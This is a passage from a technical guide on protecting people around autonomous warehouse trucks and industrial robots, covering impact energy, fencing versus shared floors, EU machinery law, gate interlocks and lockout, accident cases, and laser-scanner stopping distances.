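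### Energy, and contact as a fallback

If detection fails and the truck hits someone, the outcome depends largely on the truck's kinetic energy. This is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a truck at 0.3 m/s has one twenty-fifth of the energy it has at 1.5 m/s. The last column below gives the average force on a person when the machine pins them against a wall, assuming that its motor cuts out on contact, its brakes do nothing, and the bumper and the person's body compress by a total of 10 cm.

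| Machine | Speed | Kinetic energy | Average force on a pinned person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 kg robot | 1.5 m/s | 56 J | 0.6 kN |
| 1,500 kg truck | 0.3 m/s | 68 J | 0.7 kN |
| 1,500 kg truck | 1.2 m/s | 1.1 kJ | 11 kN |
| 1,500 kg truck | 1.5 m/s | 1.7 kJ | 17 kN |
| Haul truck, assumed 400 t | 0.3 m/s | 18 kJ | 180 kN |
| Haul truck, assumed 400 t | 40 km/h | 25 MJ | A body would not stop the truck |

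A force of 0.7 kN is roughly the weight of an adult, while 17 kN is more than the weight of the truck itself.

Designers of collaborative robot arms can accept contact within limits. As *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) explains, the specification ISO/TS 15066 requires measures that either prevent collisions or keep force and pressure below a limit for each region of the body. Those force limits are at most a few hundred newtons (0.1 kN is 100 newtons). Even the slow truck in the table would exceed them if it pinned someone without braking, so a truck's bumper needs both padding and a switch that applies the brakes.

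A person in the open is in much less danger than one against a wall. If the 1,500 kg truck hits a 75 kg person who is free to move, it pushes the person along, and the impact absorbs only about 80 J of the truck's 1.7 kJ. The person may still fall or go under the wheels, but the truck's full energy doesn't go into crushing them. This is another reason for the 500 mm clearance, and a reason to look for pinning points in step 2.

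Stopping on contact is a plausible last resort for a light robot, or for a warehouse truck that moves at crawling speed and has a deep, soft bumper. At 1.5 m/s, it may limit the harm in open space, but a designer shouldn't rely on it near walls and racks.

Every protective measure for a haul truck has to work before contact, because a speed limit low enough to make contact tolerable would end production. At 40 km/h the truck has nearly 15,000 times the energy of the warehouse truck at 1.5 m/s, and it would have to slow to 9 cm per second to have the same energy. Keeping people on foot away from running trucks is therefore the natural starting point in a mine, even where detection works well.

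### What each design costs in throughput

Not counting the time needed to accelerate and brake, a truck takes 40 s to travel a 60 m aisle at 1.5 m/s, 50 s at 1.2 m/s and 200 s at 0.3 m/s.

According to Pilz, the choice is then between declaring several operating hazard zones, where trucks drive more slowly, and running at full speed but stopping whenever someone is in the way. Driving the whole aisle at 1.2 m/s adds 10 s to each trip. If each stop also adds 10 s, running at full speed is quicker as long as trucks meet fewer than one person per trip on average.

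A truck that muted its detection for the whole aisle would lose 160 s per trip. If it muted detection only for the last 3 m before a rack, it would lose 8 s, because it would cover that distance in 10 s instead of 2 s. Layouts should therefore keep muted stretches short, and the time saved is usually enough to persuade a production manager.

A comparison between sharing and fencing has to count the time lost across the whole fleet. If eight vehicles share a floor with people and have a total of 120 encounters an hour, each delaying one vehicle by 10 s, the fleet loses 20 of its 480 vehicle-minutes each hour, or about 4%. If the same vehicles work behind a fence and each entry stops all eight for five minutes, the fleet loses 40 vehicle-minutes per entry. One entry every two hours therefore loses as much time as sharing the floor. If people have to enter more often than that, the fleet loses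 more time with the fence.

In general, the break-even number of entries per hour is

(encounters per hour × seconds per encounter) ÷ (vehicles stopped × seconds per entry)

With the figures above, this is 1,200 ÷ 2,400, or half an entry per hour. The result is sensitive to its assumptions:

- If internal barriers divide the fenced floor so that an entry stops only two of the eight vehicles, people can enter every half hour for the same loss.
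- If each vehicle that brakes on the shared floor also holds up one behind it, sharing costs twice as much, and the fence breaks even at one entry an hour.
- If both fleets double in size and each vehicle meets as many people as before, the break-even stays at one entry every two hours. But 16 vehicles will probably drop twice as many boxes, so technicians may have to enter every hour, and the fenced fleet then loses about 8% of its time while the shared one still loses 4%. Large fenced floors need internal sections for this reason.

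The shared and fenced floors can have the same throughput but different risks. Over 6,000 operating hours a year, people on the shared floor encounter moving vehicles 720,000 times, and their safety depends each time on the vehicle detecting them and braking. People enter the fenced floor 3,000 times a year, and the vehicles stand still during each entry if the interlock works. Where the two designs cost about the same, this difference favours the fence. However, a person inside the fence stays for up to five minutes, often working within reach of a machine, so the fence keeps this advantage only if the entry procedure is sound.

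### What EU law allows

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, requires enclosure or detection, "or both where necessary", depending on the risk assessment. It describes the enclosure as "a peripheral protection system comprising guards or protective devices", so it need not be a fence. A light curtain or a scanner along the edge can count as a protective device. The regulation sets no clearance or speed for either option, so the designer has to take those from a standard or justify them in the risk assessment.

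The manufacturer's instructions must describe the machine's intended travel and working areas and its danger zones, which limits how a site can later change those areas. A site that buys trucks for a fenced area and removes the fence a year later may be using them outside the conditions the manufacturer assessed, even if the trucks have scanners.

The regulation also limits remote supervision, which CEN, the European standards body, lists as a new requirement. Where a machine needs a supervisory function, a remote supervisor may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. Even then, the supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices must be working. A control room therefore can't switch off a truck's scanner to move it past a person and clear a traffic jam. If the supervisory function is inactive,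 the machine must not be able to operate.

A shared floor may also involve a more demanding approval process than a fence. The regulation requires an independent notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", such as a camera system that keeps learning how to recognise people. The wording is less clear about a system that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes before sale, so a buyer should ask which procedure the manufacturer followed.

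The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The first printed version gave 14 January, which some documents still use, but a correction changed the date, as a table by IBF Solutions shows. Member states can't block the sale of machines that comply with the old Machinery Directive and were placed on the market before the start date, so two trucks that arrive at a site a few months apart may come under different rules.

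The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law of July 2026, kept the date but changed the rules that will follow it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now be set under the Machinery Regulation, in a further act due by 2 August 2028. Until then, under the amending text on EUR-Lex, manufacturers can use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show that their AI systems comply. A site that plans a shared floor around AI-based detection should expect more detailed rules while its first trucks are still in use.

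### Where each design works best

Fencing works best for heavy, fast or closely packed machines in an area that people seldom need to enter. It protects people regardless of how they stand, what they wear or whether a scanner can detect their feet, and a supervisor can check a closed gate at a glance. It can also save floor space. A truck one metre wide needs a 2 m aisle to run at full speed among people. In a confined zone, where nobody needs escape space, a 1.2 m aisle might be enough, which is 40% narrower. The saving disappears if technicians have to walk through those aisles while trucks run, because they would need escape space. Fences are awkward to move when the layout changes, and they can cut off walking routes that people need.

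Sharing is most attractive where people and machines work in the same place. If workers fetch parts by hand from an aisle that trucks also supply, a fence would need a gate that opened every few minutes, and the fleet in the example above would hardly move. The Korean accidents also suggest that people under time pressure look for ways around barriers that keep them from their work. A shared floor has no such barriers, and a stop usually holds up one vehicle instead of eight. But it needs vehicles of moderate energy, full clearances and detection that works at every encounter. Even then, the standard doesn't cover someone who steps sideways into a truck's path, so the site has to deal with blind corners and doorways itself.

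Separation by time suits areas that both groups need at predictable hours. Trucks could restock shelves from 22:00 to 06:00 and leave the aisles to pickers during the day. Heavy machines can then use the same floor as people without relying on detection at every encounter, and neither group needs its own aisles. However, a fleet that could work around the clock loses two thirds of its hours on that timetable, compared with 4% on the shared floor above. That loss matters little if the restocking is night work anyway, but the design doesn't work for a continuous process.

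Time separation can also reduce lost vehicle time in a fenced area. If a fleet of eight vehicles stops for four separate five-minute entries in a shift, it loses 160 vehicle-minutes. If several technicians can do all four jobs in one ten-minute window, it loses 80.

Where people and autonomous trucks use the same area at different times, the danger comes at the changeover. A cleaner may still be in an aisle when the trucks start, or a picker may arrive early. A posted timetable is only information for use, the last step in ISO 12100's order of risk reduction. The site still needs locked doors or detection at the entrances, and a way to confirm that everyone has left.

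A single warehouse can use all of these designs. The following areas are hypothetical and assume one-metre-wide trucks of 1,500 kg with active detection unless stated otherwise:

| Area | Who enters | Deciding fact | Design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense storage with 1.2 m aisles | A technician, once a shift | No escape space | Fence, with internal sections |
| Main aisle, 2.5 m wide | Pickers, constantly | Clearance and detection are both adequate | Share at rated speed |
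| Last 3 m before each rack | Pickers, occasionally | The truck mutes its detection | Share at 0.3 m/s, with markings |
| Loading dock | Lorry drivers from other companies | Visitors lack training, and trailers hide people from scanners | Separate by time, with interlocked doors |
| Approach to an emergency exit | Everyone, in an evacuation | A stopped truck could block the way out | Reroute the trucks |

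Emergency exits need to be handled differently because either a fence or a protective stop could make an evacuation more dangerous. A truck that correctly detects a crowd will stop in front of it and stay there. Pilz lists stopping at emergency exits among the danger spots a site has to deal with, and the simplest remedy is to route trucks away from the exits.

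## Fencing machines in and letting people enter

A fenced storage block still needs openings so that trucks can carry goods through and technicians can get in when something jams. Most of the difficulty in designing a fenced zone lies in these openings. *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026), a guide from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), sets out requirements for a "restricted area without access", which people don't normally enter. Guards or walls must surround the area, opening a door must act on the control of the vehicles, and every door must also work as an escape door. The area also needs a clear display of its status and a maintenance mode for work inside. It is close to the confined zone in ISO 3691-4, the standard that the guide leaves in force for warehouse trucks.

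### How high and how far away

A fence has to stop people from reaching the machines as well as from walking up to them. ISO 13857 sets the distance between a fence and a dangerous moving part, based on the height of each. These figures come from Troax's *Safety Guide*, a brochure on machine guards:

| Height of the dangerous part | Distance behind a 1.4 m fence | Behind a 1.6 m fence | Behind a 1.8 m fence |
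| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 m | 0.8 m | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.8 m | 0 |
| 1.4 m | 1.1 m | 0.9 m | 0.8 m |
| 2.0 m | 1.1 m | 0.9 m | 0.8 m |

A low truck with no dangerous part above 1 m can run right behind a 1.8 m fence, but a 1.4 m fence requires a metre of empty floor between it and the truck. Along a 60 m aisle, the taller fence therefore frees 60 m² of floor. If the truck carries loads up to 1.4 m high, the taller fence frees only 18 m². Troax advises against fences lower than 1.4 m without additional safety measures.

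The zeros in the table apply only if nobody can reach through the fence. *Protecting Automated Loading and Unloading Points* (Dietrich, Soranno and colleagues, 2017), a white paper from the sensor maker SICK, gives the distances needed between a fence with openings and the hazard. Square openings of 20–30 mm need 120 mm. The distance rises to 850 mm for openings above 40 mm, because a whole arm fits through.

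None of these figures covers climbing, or a truck driving into the fence from inside. A mesh panel that keeps people out may not stop a truck. A buyer should ask how much energy a panel can absorb and compare that with the kinetic energy of a loaded truck at full speed.

### Openings that pass trucks but not people

On 30 March 2004 a worker at a US maker of vehicle transmission parts died inside a robot cell whose gates were closed. OSHA's record of the accident, which SafetyNow's *Warehouse Automation* reprints, describes solid walls on three sides, a chain-link fence on the fourth, and interlocked gates. The worker entered while the robot was running, and its arm trapped the worker's head or neck against a testing machine. The record suggests that the worker climbed the fence or crawled through an opening where a conveyor carried products out, but it gives no reason for the entry.

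The interlocks could stop the robot only when people entered through the gates. The conveyor opening may have been a second way in, where nothing would stop the robot. Any opening for a pallet truck is more than 550 mm across, and according to Dietrich and colleagues, a person can get through an opening that large, so it needs additional technical protection.

Small boxes can pass through a tunnel that is too narrow for a person. For larger loads, Dietrich and colleagues describe several options:

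- A lock with a light curtain at each end works like an airlock. One curtain protects the machines' side while a worker loads or unloads the space between them.
- A light curtain can recognise the outline of a pallet or carrier and stop the machines if an object is too long, moves too fast or enters in the wrong way.
- Extra sensors can recognise an approaching load and mute the curtain while it passes. This is comparatively cheap, but a gap in the load can trigger a stop.

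With both pattern recognition and muting, a person who rides on the load or walks beside it may go undetected. The truck's own scanner may not help at a truck opening either. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, another sensor maker, a truck has to switch off its protective devices at some gates because they would otherwise stop it. The standards then require the site to establish the truck's position to PL d. If the gate and the truck mute their detection at the same time, neither protects a person squeezing in beside the truck.

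Narrowing the opening leaves less room for a person beside the truck, but creates a place where the truck can crush someone against the post. One solution is hinged side guards with interlocks, which can fill the gap and stop the truck when someone pushes them.

Trucks may run without detecting people inside a confined zone, so a truck leaving the zone must be checked to ensure its detection is active before it reaches a shared floor. TÜV Rheinland lists truck access to and from the confined zone among the protective measures in ISO 3691-4, alongside braking and personnel detection.

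### Gates and emergency exits

WorkSafeBC's *Worker seriously injured when struck by automated forklift* (2013) describes an accident in January 2013 at a concrete products plant in British Columbia. The plant was unstacking cured patio slabs when an alarm signalled that the trays were out of line. A worker entered the fenced area through a gate that had an alarm but no interlock, and straightened a tray. Before he could leave, an automated forklift bringing more slabs from the kiln hit him, causing serious crushing injuries.

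WorkSafeBC, the province's workplace safety agency, found that the worker had not followed the safety procedures, that workers could easily ignore them, and that supervisors had not enforced them. Nobody at the plant could recall anyone being disciplined for a violation. The gate's lack of an interlock seems to me the most important cause. Unlike an alarm, an interlock would have stopped the forklift when the gate opened, even if the worker had forgotten the procedure and no supervisor was watching.

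A simple interlock switch still leaves a problem with time. The usual formula for the distance between a protective device and the hazard is

S = K × T + C

where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time the machines take to stop, and C is an allowance for how far a person can reach before the device reacts. Dietrich and colleagues use 1.6 m/s for K and 0.5 s for T, which gives 0.8 m before the allowance. A loaded truck might take 2 s to stop, and a person could walk 3.2 m in that time. The designer can keep the trucks' paths that far from the gate, or fit a gate that stays locked until every truck has stopped. The locked gate usually wastes less floor.

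The lock must not trap anyone inside. To satisfy DGUV's requirement for escape doors, a gate has to stay locked from the outside until the trucks have stopped, but open immediately from the inside. Opening it from the inside should also stop the trucks, because the person escaping may have to cross their path and a rescuer may enter through the same gate.

### One entry, step by step

Suppose a box has fallen between two racks in a zone with eight trucks. ISO 3691-4 uses the term "method statement" for a document that sets out how to do such a job safely. For this entry it could have six steps:

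1. **Request entry.** The technician asks at the gate, and the fleet software has the trucks finish their movements and lower their loads. If the technician skips the request and simply opens the gate, trucks stop wherever they are, perhaps with a pallet half on a rack.
2. **Stop the trucks.** A safety control, separate from the route planner, stops them and then unlocks the gate. Without this step the technician is in the position of the worker in British Columbia.
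3. **Isolate the energy.** The technician disconnects the power of any machine they will work on, secures anything that could fall, and tries to start the machine to check. If they skip this, the repair itself can set the machine moving.
4. **Take a personal key or fit a personal lock.** Each person who enters has their own, and the machines can't restart until all the keys are back or all the locks are off. Otherwise a colleague can restart the machines with someone inside.
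5. **Check that the zone is empty.** The last person looks behind racks and machines on the way out. Without this check, somebody who followed the technician in without a key could still be there.
6. **Leave and restart.** Someone closes the gate and then presses a reset button outside. If closing the gate were enough to restart the trucks, a colleague tidying up could set them moving.

On a shared floor, a truck may restart automatically once a person has stepped out of its way, but inside a fence it should not, because someone may still be there out of view.

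### Why a stopped machine can still move

In June 2016 an assembly line stopped at a car parts plant in Alabama, and a 20-year-old worker went into a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA found that the company had no procedures to prevent machinery from starting during maintenance (Claims Journal, 2016).

A machine that has stopped because of a fault may restart when it receives a signal, and the person clearing the fault can trigger that signal. OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout* describes a worker who was injured this way while freeing a jammed robot arm inside its cage. The worker had not locked out the equipment and tripped an electric eye, which caused the arm to go through its cycle and strike the worker. The employer argued that isolation was unnecessary because the arm couldn't move once the gate was open and could be restarted only by closing the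 gate and pressing several buttons. But the arm did move, which is a good reason not to treat an interlock as a substitute for isolation.

Cutting the power may not be enough either. ISO 14118, the standard on unexpected start-up, also covers stored energy, such as gravity and compressed springs, and outside influences such as wind, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery*. A raised fork in a warehouse is one example of stored energy. The standard's contents list (ISO, 2017) includes provisions for verifying that the energy supply is isolated and that stored energy is gone or restrained.

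Isolation is harder with trucks than with fixed robots. A robot bolted to the floor gets its power through a cable, so a switch at the gate can disconnect it. Trucks carry batteries, so the gate switch can only send them a stop signal. The technician can disconnect the jammed truck, but the other seven still have battery power, and only the control signal keeps them from moving.

If the gate sends a single "stop" message, a truck that loses its radio link may never receive it. It's safer if trucks can move only while they receive a continuous permission signal, so that losing the link stops them. DGUV also wants vehicles to be in a safe standby mode while people are inside, and staff to move them only one at a time, at reduced speed and under manual control.

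### Restarting with someone inside

According to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, an 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure on 2 December 2024 to clean a sensor. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot, as intended. A coworker who didn't know anyone was inside then reset the robot from the control panel, and it killed the 18-year-old.

A personal lock is meant to keep a robot from starting while a worker is inside its cell. In a case described by Michigan State University, a worker had not put his lock on the key for the cell's gate. He was kneeling in front of a parts rack when a transfer robot started up and killed him. Coworkers found the gate closed, its key inserted and the robot in automatic mode.

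A site with 3,000 entries a year can't rely on everyone remembering to use their own lock. If people skip it in one entry out of 100, and a colleague resets the machines too early in one out of 100, both mistakes will happen in the same entry about once every three years, assuming they are independent. A rushed shift makes both more likely, so they will probably coincide more often. The lock is much harder to skip if the gate opens only when someone removes a key and the control system can't start without that key, but each additional person still has to take their own key.

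Dietrich and colleagues require the reset button to be out of reach from inside the hazardous area, at a spot with a clear view of the whole area. Few warehouses have a spot from which a person can see behind every rack, so large zones need another way to confirm that nobody is still inside.

A new standard, ISO 12895, covers spaces that a person can enter completely. The contents list of the draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), includes presence sensing, functions that block a reset, warnings before start-up, and resets that people must perform in sequence within a time limit. For example, the last person out might press a button deep inside the zone, where they can see the hidden corners, then have 30 seconds to leave and press another outside. The final draft was in its approval phase in June 2026, according to ISO's *Safety of machinery* page.

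### Stopping the fleet, one section or one area on the map

To lose less working time, a site can stop only the trucks in one fenced section. It can also leave the floor open and have the fleet software keep trucks out of an area around the technician. DGUV allows a maintenance mode for "defined parts" of an area, but each method tolerates different failures. The table assumes that the trucks have no active personnel detection:

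| What goes wrong | All trucks stopped | One section fenced off and stopped | One area blocked in software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The technician wanders into the next aisle | Protected | Protected if the barrier keeps them in | Not protected |
| The route planner sends a truck to the wrong place | Protected | Protected if the barrier can stop the truck | Not protected |
| A truck miscalculates its own position | Protected | Protected if the barrier can stop the truck | Not protected |
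| One truck fails to stop | At risk | At risk from trucks in that section | At risk from any truck nearby |
| A colleague restarts too early | At risk without personal locks | At risk without personal locks | At risk without personal locks |

An ordinary software block shouldn't be the only protection for a person on foot. It is much easier to justify if a safety-rated system checks the trucks' positions and stops any that cross the boundary, or if the trucks also have active personnel detection. The technician still has to stay inside an area that may be visible only on a screen.

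Physical sections can also fail. In a second death described by Michigan State University, three robot cells stood in a row with safety doors between them. A worker apparently stepped over the lowered door between Cells 3 and 2 and stood in Cell 2 to work on the robot from Cell 3. A robot from Cell 1 then reached into Cell 2 with a part and crushed her head. The outer gates of Cells 1 and 2 were closed with their interlocks in place, and nobody had locked out the robots in Cells 1 and 3.

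Isolating Cell 2 alone would not have protected her, because a machine from the adjacent cell could reach into it. Before a site relies on isolating individual sections, it should identify every machine that can enter or reach into each one and include those machines in that section's lockout. The barriers between sections also need to be as high and as hard to climb as the outer fence.

### Faults, shortcuts and layout

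Most of these people were hurt while dealing with a fault or doing maintenance. They were straightening a tray, clearing or cleaning a sensor, or freeing a jammed arm. Nobody recorded why the worker who died in 2004 went in. OSHA also says that many robot accidents happen during non-routine work such as maintenance, testing and setup, which fits Layne's findings on deaths.

No machine in these cases broke through a fence and hit someone outside. This is consistent with fences working well during normal operation, but it can't show how well, because accident reports don't record the times a fence kept someone out.

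Critics of fencing can argue that fences create their own danger, because if a small repair stops a whole fleet, people will find a way to avoid the shutdown. Accident reports give this some support. In 1981 the Japanese maintenance worker Kenji Urada died while trying to fix a robot behind a fence. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) says he bypassed this protection, for unknown reasons. Before a robot killed an American die-cast operator in 1984, fellow workers had seen him inside its working area while it was running and had warned him. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* suggests that his behaviour may have been the major factor. But the barrier also had gaps, which the employer fenced off only after his death.

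Stricter discipline might reduce such entries, but it doesn't remove the reason for them. Fetching a box may take 30 seconds, while following the entry procedure takes five minutes and stops eight trucks. A site with ten faults a day would lose 400 vehicle-minutes to proper entries. If technicians could fix six of the ten from outside, and each of the other four stopped only a section with two trucks, the loss would fall to 40 vehicle-minutes and people would have much less to gain from a shortcut.

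In its contents list, the draft successor to ISO 12100 classes placing setting and maintenance points outside hazard zones as inherently safe design. A designer can use the reach distances to decide where these points go. If a sensor sits 500 mm behind a small opening in the fence and the trucks pass more than 850 mm from the opening, a technician can clean the sensor by hand while the trucks run. Clearing larger jams requires a hatch with an interlock that stops only the machines within reach.

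Where tools are kept also matters. In another fatal case described by Michigan State University, the handheld controls for the robots were kept on top of a control panel on the other side of the cell. Workers had to lift them over the barrier and then cross the cell to get them. Moving the controls would have removed a reason to walk through the cell.

Layout has limits, since each additional section needs its own gates and truck openings, and someone will still have to go inside when a pallet collapses in the middle of the floor. Removing the fence wouldn't solve this either, because a technician who clears a jam on a shared floor still has to isolate the machine and reach into it.

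A site can compare its fault log with its gate log to check whether people are bypassing the gate. If technicians cleared ten faults inside the fence last week but the gate opened only four times, they either cleared more than one fault on some visits or got in another way.

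## Detecting people and stopping in time on a shared floor

On a shared floor, no locked gate keeps people away from the trucks, so each truck has to detect the people in its way and stop before it reaches them. In the earlier example of eight vehicles, that happens 720,000 times a year. Designers usually calculate the distance a truck needs for this by assuming that the person stands still in front of it, but people on a working floor also walk, kneel and step out of doorways.

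### From the scanner to the brake

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane, usually a little above the floor, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Within this plane, the designer defines a protective field that covers the area the truck needs to stop. When the scanner detects something in the field, it signals a safety controller, which is separate from the computer that plans the route. The controller cuts the drive power and applies the brakes.

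The scanner reacts only to objects at least about 70 mm wide, according to MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection*, a manual page from a maker of mobile robots. It can therefore detect a leg, but DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide to positioning sensors, indicates that this threshold is too coarse to detect an arm reliably.

Personnel detection and braking control must both meet at least PL d. If either fails, the other can't protect anyone. According to Pilz, the emergency stop also needs PL d. Overspeed detection needs PL c, and load handling needs only PL b, though the risk assessment often requires a higher level.

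Failure rates add up when one safety function runs through several parts. Suppose the scanner, the controller and the brake control each fail dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. Each part meets PL d on its own, but together they fail dangerously 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is only PL c. A buyer should ask for the calculation for the whole function, not just the parts' data sheets.

### How far a truck travels before it stops

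A truck keeps moving at full speed while the scanner, controller and brakes respond, and then slows down. Its stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

where v is its speed, t the response time and a the rate at which the brakes slow it. At 1.5 m/s, with a response time of 0.3 s and braking at 1.0 m/s², the truck travels 0.45 m before the brakes act and 1.13 m while braking, or about 1.6 m in all. At 0.3 m/s it needs only 0.14 m.

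The response time includes a delay inside the scanner. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* explains that, by default, a scanner has to detect an object in two successive revolutions before it reacts. If each revolution takes 40 ms, the delay is 80 ms, in which a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s travels 12 cm. A technician who raises the number of revolutions to eight so that dust stops triggering the scanner adds 36 cm to the stopping distance and has to lengthen the protective field to match.

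The protective field also needs margins. A SICK scanner manual hosted by ManualsHive adds four supplements to the stopping distance:

- 100 mm as a general supplement
- an allowance for measurement errors caused by reflectors near the truck's route
- an allowance for trucks with little ground clearance
- an allowance for brakes that weaken with wear

The ground-clearance supplement protects feet. The scanner detects a shin, but the toes stick out past the shin, and a truck with low ground clearance could run over them before it stops. Sanders and colleagues found broken feet and legs in accidents with mobile robots.

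If worn brakes lose a tenth of their force, the braking distance grows by about 0.13 m. With the general supplement, the field for 1.5 m/s is then about 1.8 m long, before any allowance for reflectors or feet. According to DGUV, the 2025 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on positioning protective devices, describes supplements of this kind, which the 2010 edition didn't. A study published by DGUV began from the observation that laser scanner fields are sometimes the wrong size in practice.

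All of this is for a person who stands still. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s used earlier for gates comes from ISO 13855, and DGUV reports that tests with 20 people in a simulated robot cell confirmed that value. A truck braking from 1.5 m/s takes 1.8 s to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it covers 2.9 m. The two have to be about 4.5 m apart when the scanner detects the person if the truck is to stop before they meet:

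| Truck speed | Stopping distance | Stopping time | Distance a person walks meanwhile | Separation needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.6 m | 1.8 s | 2.9 m | 4.5 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.1 m | 1.5 s | 2.4 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.9 s | 1.4 m | 1.8 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.14 m | 0.6 s | 1.0 m | 1.1 m |

With a 1.8 m field, a person who keeps walking meets the truck after about 0.6 s, while it is still moving at 1.2 m/s. Most people approaching a truck will see it and stop, but somebody carrying a tall box may not. A person running at 3 m/s covers 5.4 m while the truck stops, which raises the separation needed to 7 m. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 didn't cover running, jumping or falling, according to CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010*.

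With a 4.5 m protective field, the truck would also stop for people who are standing still or walking away at a safe distance. Designers more commonly add a warning field beyond the protective field. Dematic's *Safety Standards for AGVs* describes trucks that adjust their speed when something enters the warning field and stop if it reaches the protective field. If the slowing function isn't safety-rated, the protective field still has to be long enough for the truck to stop from full speed.

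### Changing the field with speed and steering

A truck with a fixed 1.8 m field in front of it could never drive up to a conveyor. Scanners therefore store many fields for different speeds. The scanner that Pilz describes in *Safe automation of automated guided vehicle systems* can switch between up to 70 zones. Wheel sensors measure the truck's speed, and the controller selects the matching field.

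A truck must switch to the longer field before it speeds up and keep that field until it has slowed down. If it travels at 1.5 m/s with the field for 0.3 m/s, which is roughly a quarter of a metre long, it will hit a person at full speed because it covers 0.45 m before the brakes act. Keyence's *Safety Laser Scanners* describes a check in which the scanner reports an error if a switching command arrives out of order. Switching also takes time, and SICK's article notes that some designers have the scanner evaluate several fields at once to keep the response time down.

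A scanner's range can limit the truck's speed. At 3 m/s, the truck in the example would need 5.4 m to stop, so a scanner with a 5 m protective range couldn't protect people in front of the truck. According to another scanner manual on ManualsHive, the designer should then reduce the speed and recalculate the field.

That manual also requires a separate calculation for turns. If a truck brakes from 1.5 m/s on a curve with a 3 m radius, it stops about 0.4 m to the side of where it would have stopped on a straight line. A straight field as wide as the truck would miss someone on the inside of the curve. Manufacturers therefore configure the fields by steering angle as well as speed, as Kollmorgen's *AGV safety* explains.

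TÜV Rheinland points out that the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 sets no performance level for steering, although the performance level for detection and the tolerable speed depend on the direction of travel. If a faulty sensor indicates that the wheels are straight when they aren't, even a reliable scanner will monitor the wrong area. Designers can close this gap by having the safety controller monitor the steering angle, as the sensor maker Leuze offers, or by comparing the speeds of the wheels on two axes to determine the direction of travel, as Pilz does.

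### Obstacle avoidance is not a safety function

The route planner that steers an AMR smoothly around a pedestrian is ordinary software. Visitors may take the smooth curve as proof that the robot is safe, but it isn't. Such detours are easy to confuse with the protective stop because the same scanner can supply data for both, as it does on the AGV in Pilz's aisle example.

If the planner crashes or classifies a person as open floor, the truck keeps going and the protective field has to stop it. The protective stop must therefore work whatever the planner commands, including a sharp turn towards somebody. If the scanner develops a fault, by contrast, its self-tests should detect this and stop the truck.

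Data sheets can make it hard to tell a safety-rated stop from an unrated detour. ISO defines a "virtual bumper" as non-contact protective equipment whose signal can stop the truck or change its path or speed. A truck with one might therefore have a stop rated at performance level d (PL d), or that stop plus an unrated detour, so a buyer has to ask which actions the rating covers. An acceptance test with the avoidance function switched off should show whether the truck stops without it.

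Avoidance is still useful because a truck that slows down or steers early makes fewer protective stops, and a hard stop can shift or topple a load. Early warnings may also help keep people out of the protective zone. In the simulated robot cell that DGUV describes, people entered this invisible zone less often when a warning zone surrounded it than when they had floor markings or nothing. The robot was fixed, so the effect may differ for a truck in an aisle.

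### When somebody steps in from the side

ISO 3691-4 doesn't cover someone who steps into a truck's path too late for it to stop. This table shows what the truck in the example can do in that case, assuming that the scanner detects the person as soon as they appear and that the person then stands still.

| Distance ahead at which the person appears | Impact speed from 1.5 m/s | From 1.2 m/s | From 0.3 m/s |
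| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s | No impact |
| 0.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.1 m/s | No impact |
| 1.0 m | 1.1 m/s | 0.4 m/s | No impact |
| 1.5 m | 0.4 m/s | No impact | No impact |

A modest cut in speed helps considerably at middle distances. When somebody appears a metre ahead of the truck, travelling at 1.2 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s reduces the impact speed by more than half. If they appear half a metre ahead, a truck travelling at 1.5 m/s loses only about 4% of its kinetic energy before it hits them, and their safety depends on the clearance, the bumper and their own reactions.

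ASTM (2023) publishes a standard test in which a test piece, typically representing a leg, appears within the truck's normal stopping distance. Testers use video and a grid on the floor to measure how much kinetic energy the truck loses. The results are useful for comparing trucks, even though none of them can always avoid contact.

Widening the protective field doesn't solve the problem. A person approaching from the side can walk 2.9 m while the truck stops from 1.5 m/s, so the field would have to extend nearly 3 m on each side of the truck. In a 2.5 m aisle, the racks would keep triggering it.

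In April 2017, a temporary worker in Georgia got off a clamp truck, a forklift that grips its load from the sides, and an AGV pinned him against it. He went to hospital with pelvic and abdominal injuries, according to the federal record reproduced in RecallCheck's *Ricoh Logistics Corporation*. The record doesn't include the distance or the AGV's speed, but a driver who climbs down from a vehicle can suddenly appear within arm's length of passing traffic. The parked vehicle also takes up some of the aisle's planned clearance. Marked parking places away from AGV routes would address both problems.

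At blind corners and doorways, the usual remedy is to slow the truck. At 0.6 m/s it stops in 0.36 m, so it can avoid hitting a person who steps out half a metre ahead and then stands still. Slowing down from 1.5 m/s for a 4 m stretch adds about 4 s per trip, not counting braking and acceleration. A short railing in front of a doorway makes people walk along the aisle for a metre or two before they can cross, which brings them into the scanner's field without delaying the truck. Where neither measure is practical, a fixed sensor at the corner can signal the truck to slow down only when somebody is approaching.

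### Wet floors, raised forks and muted fields

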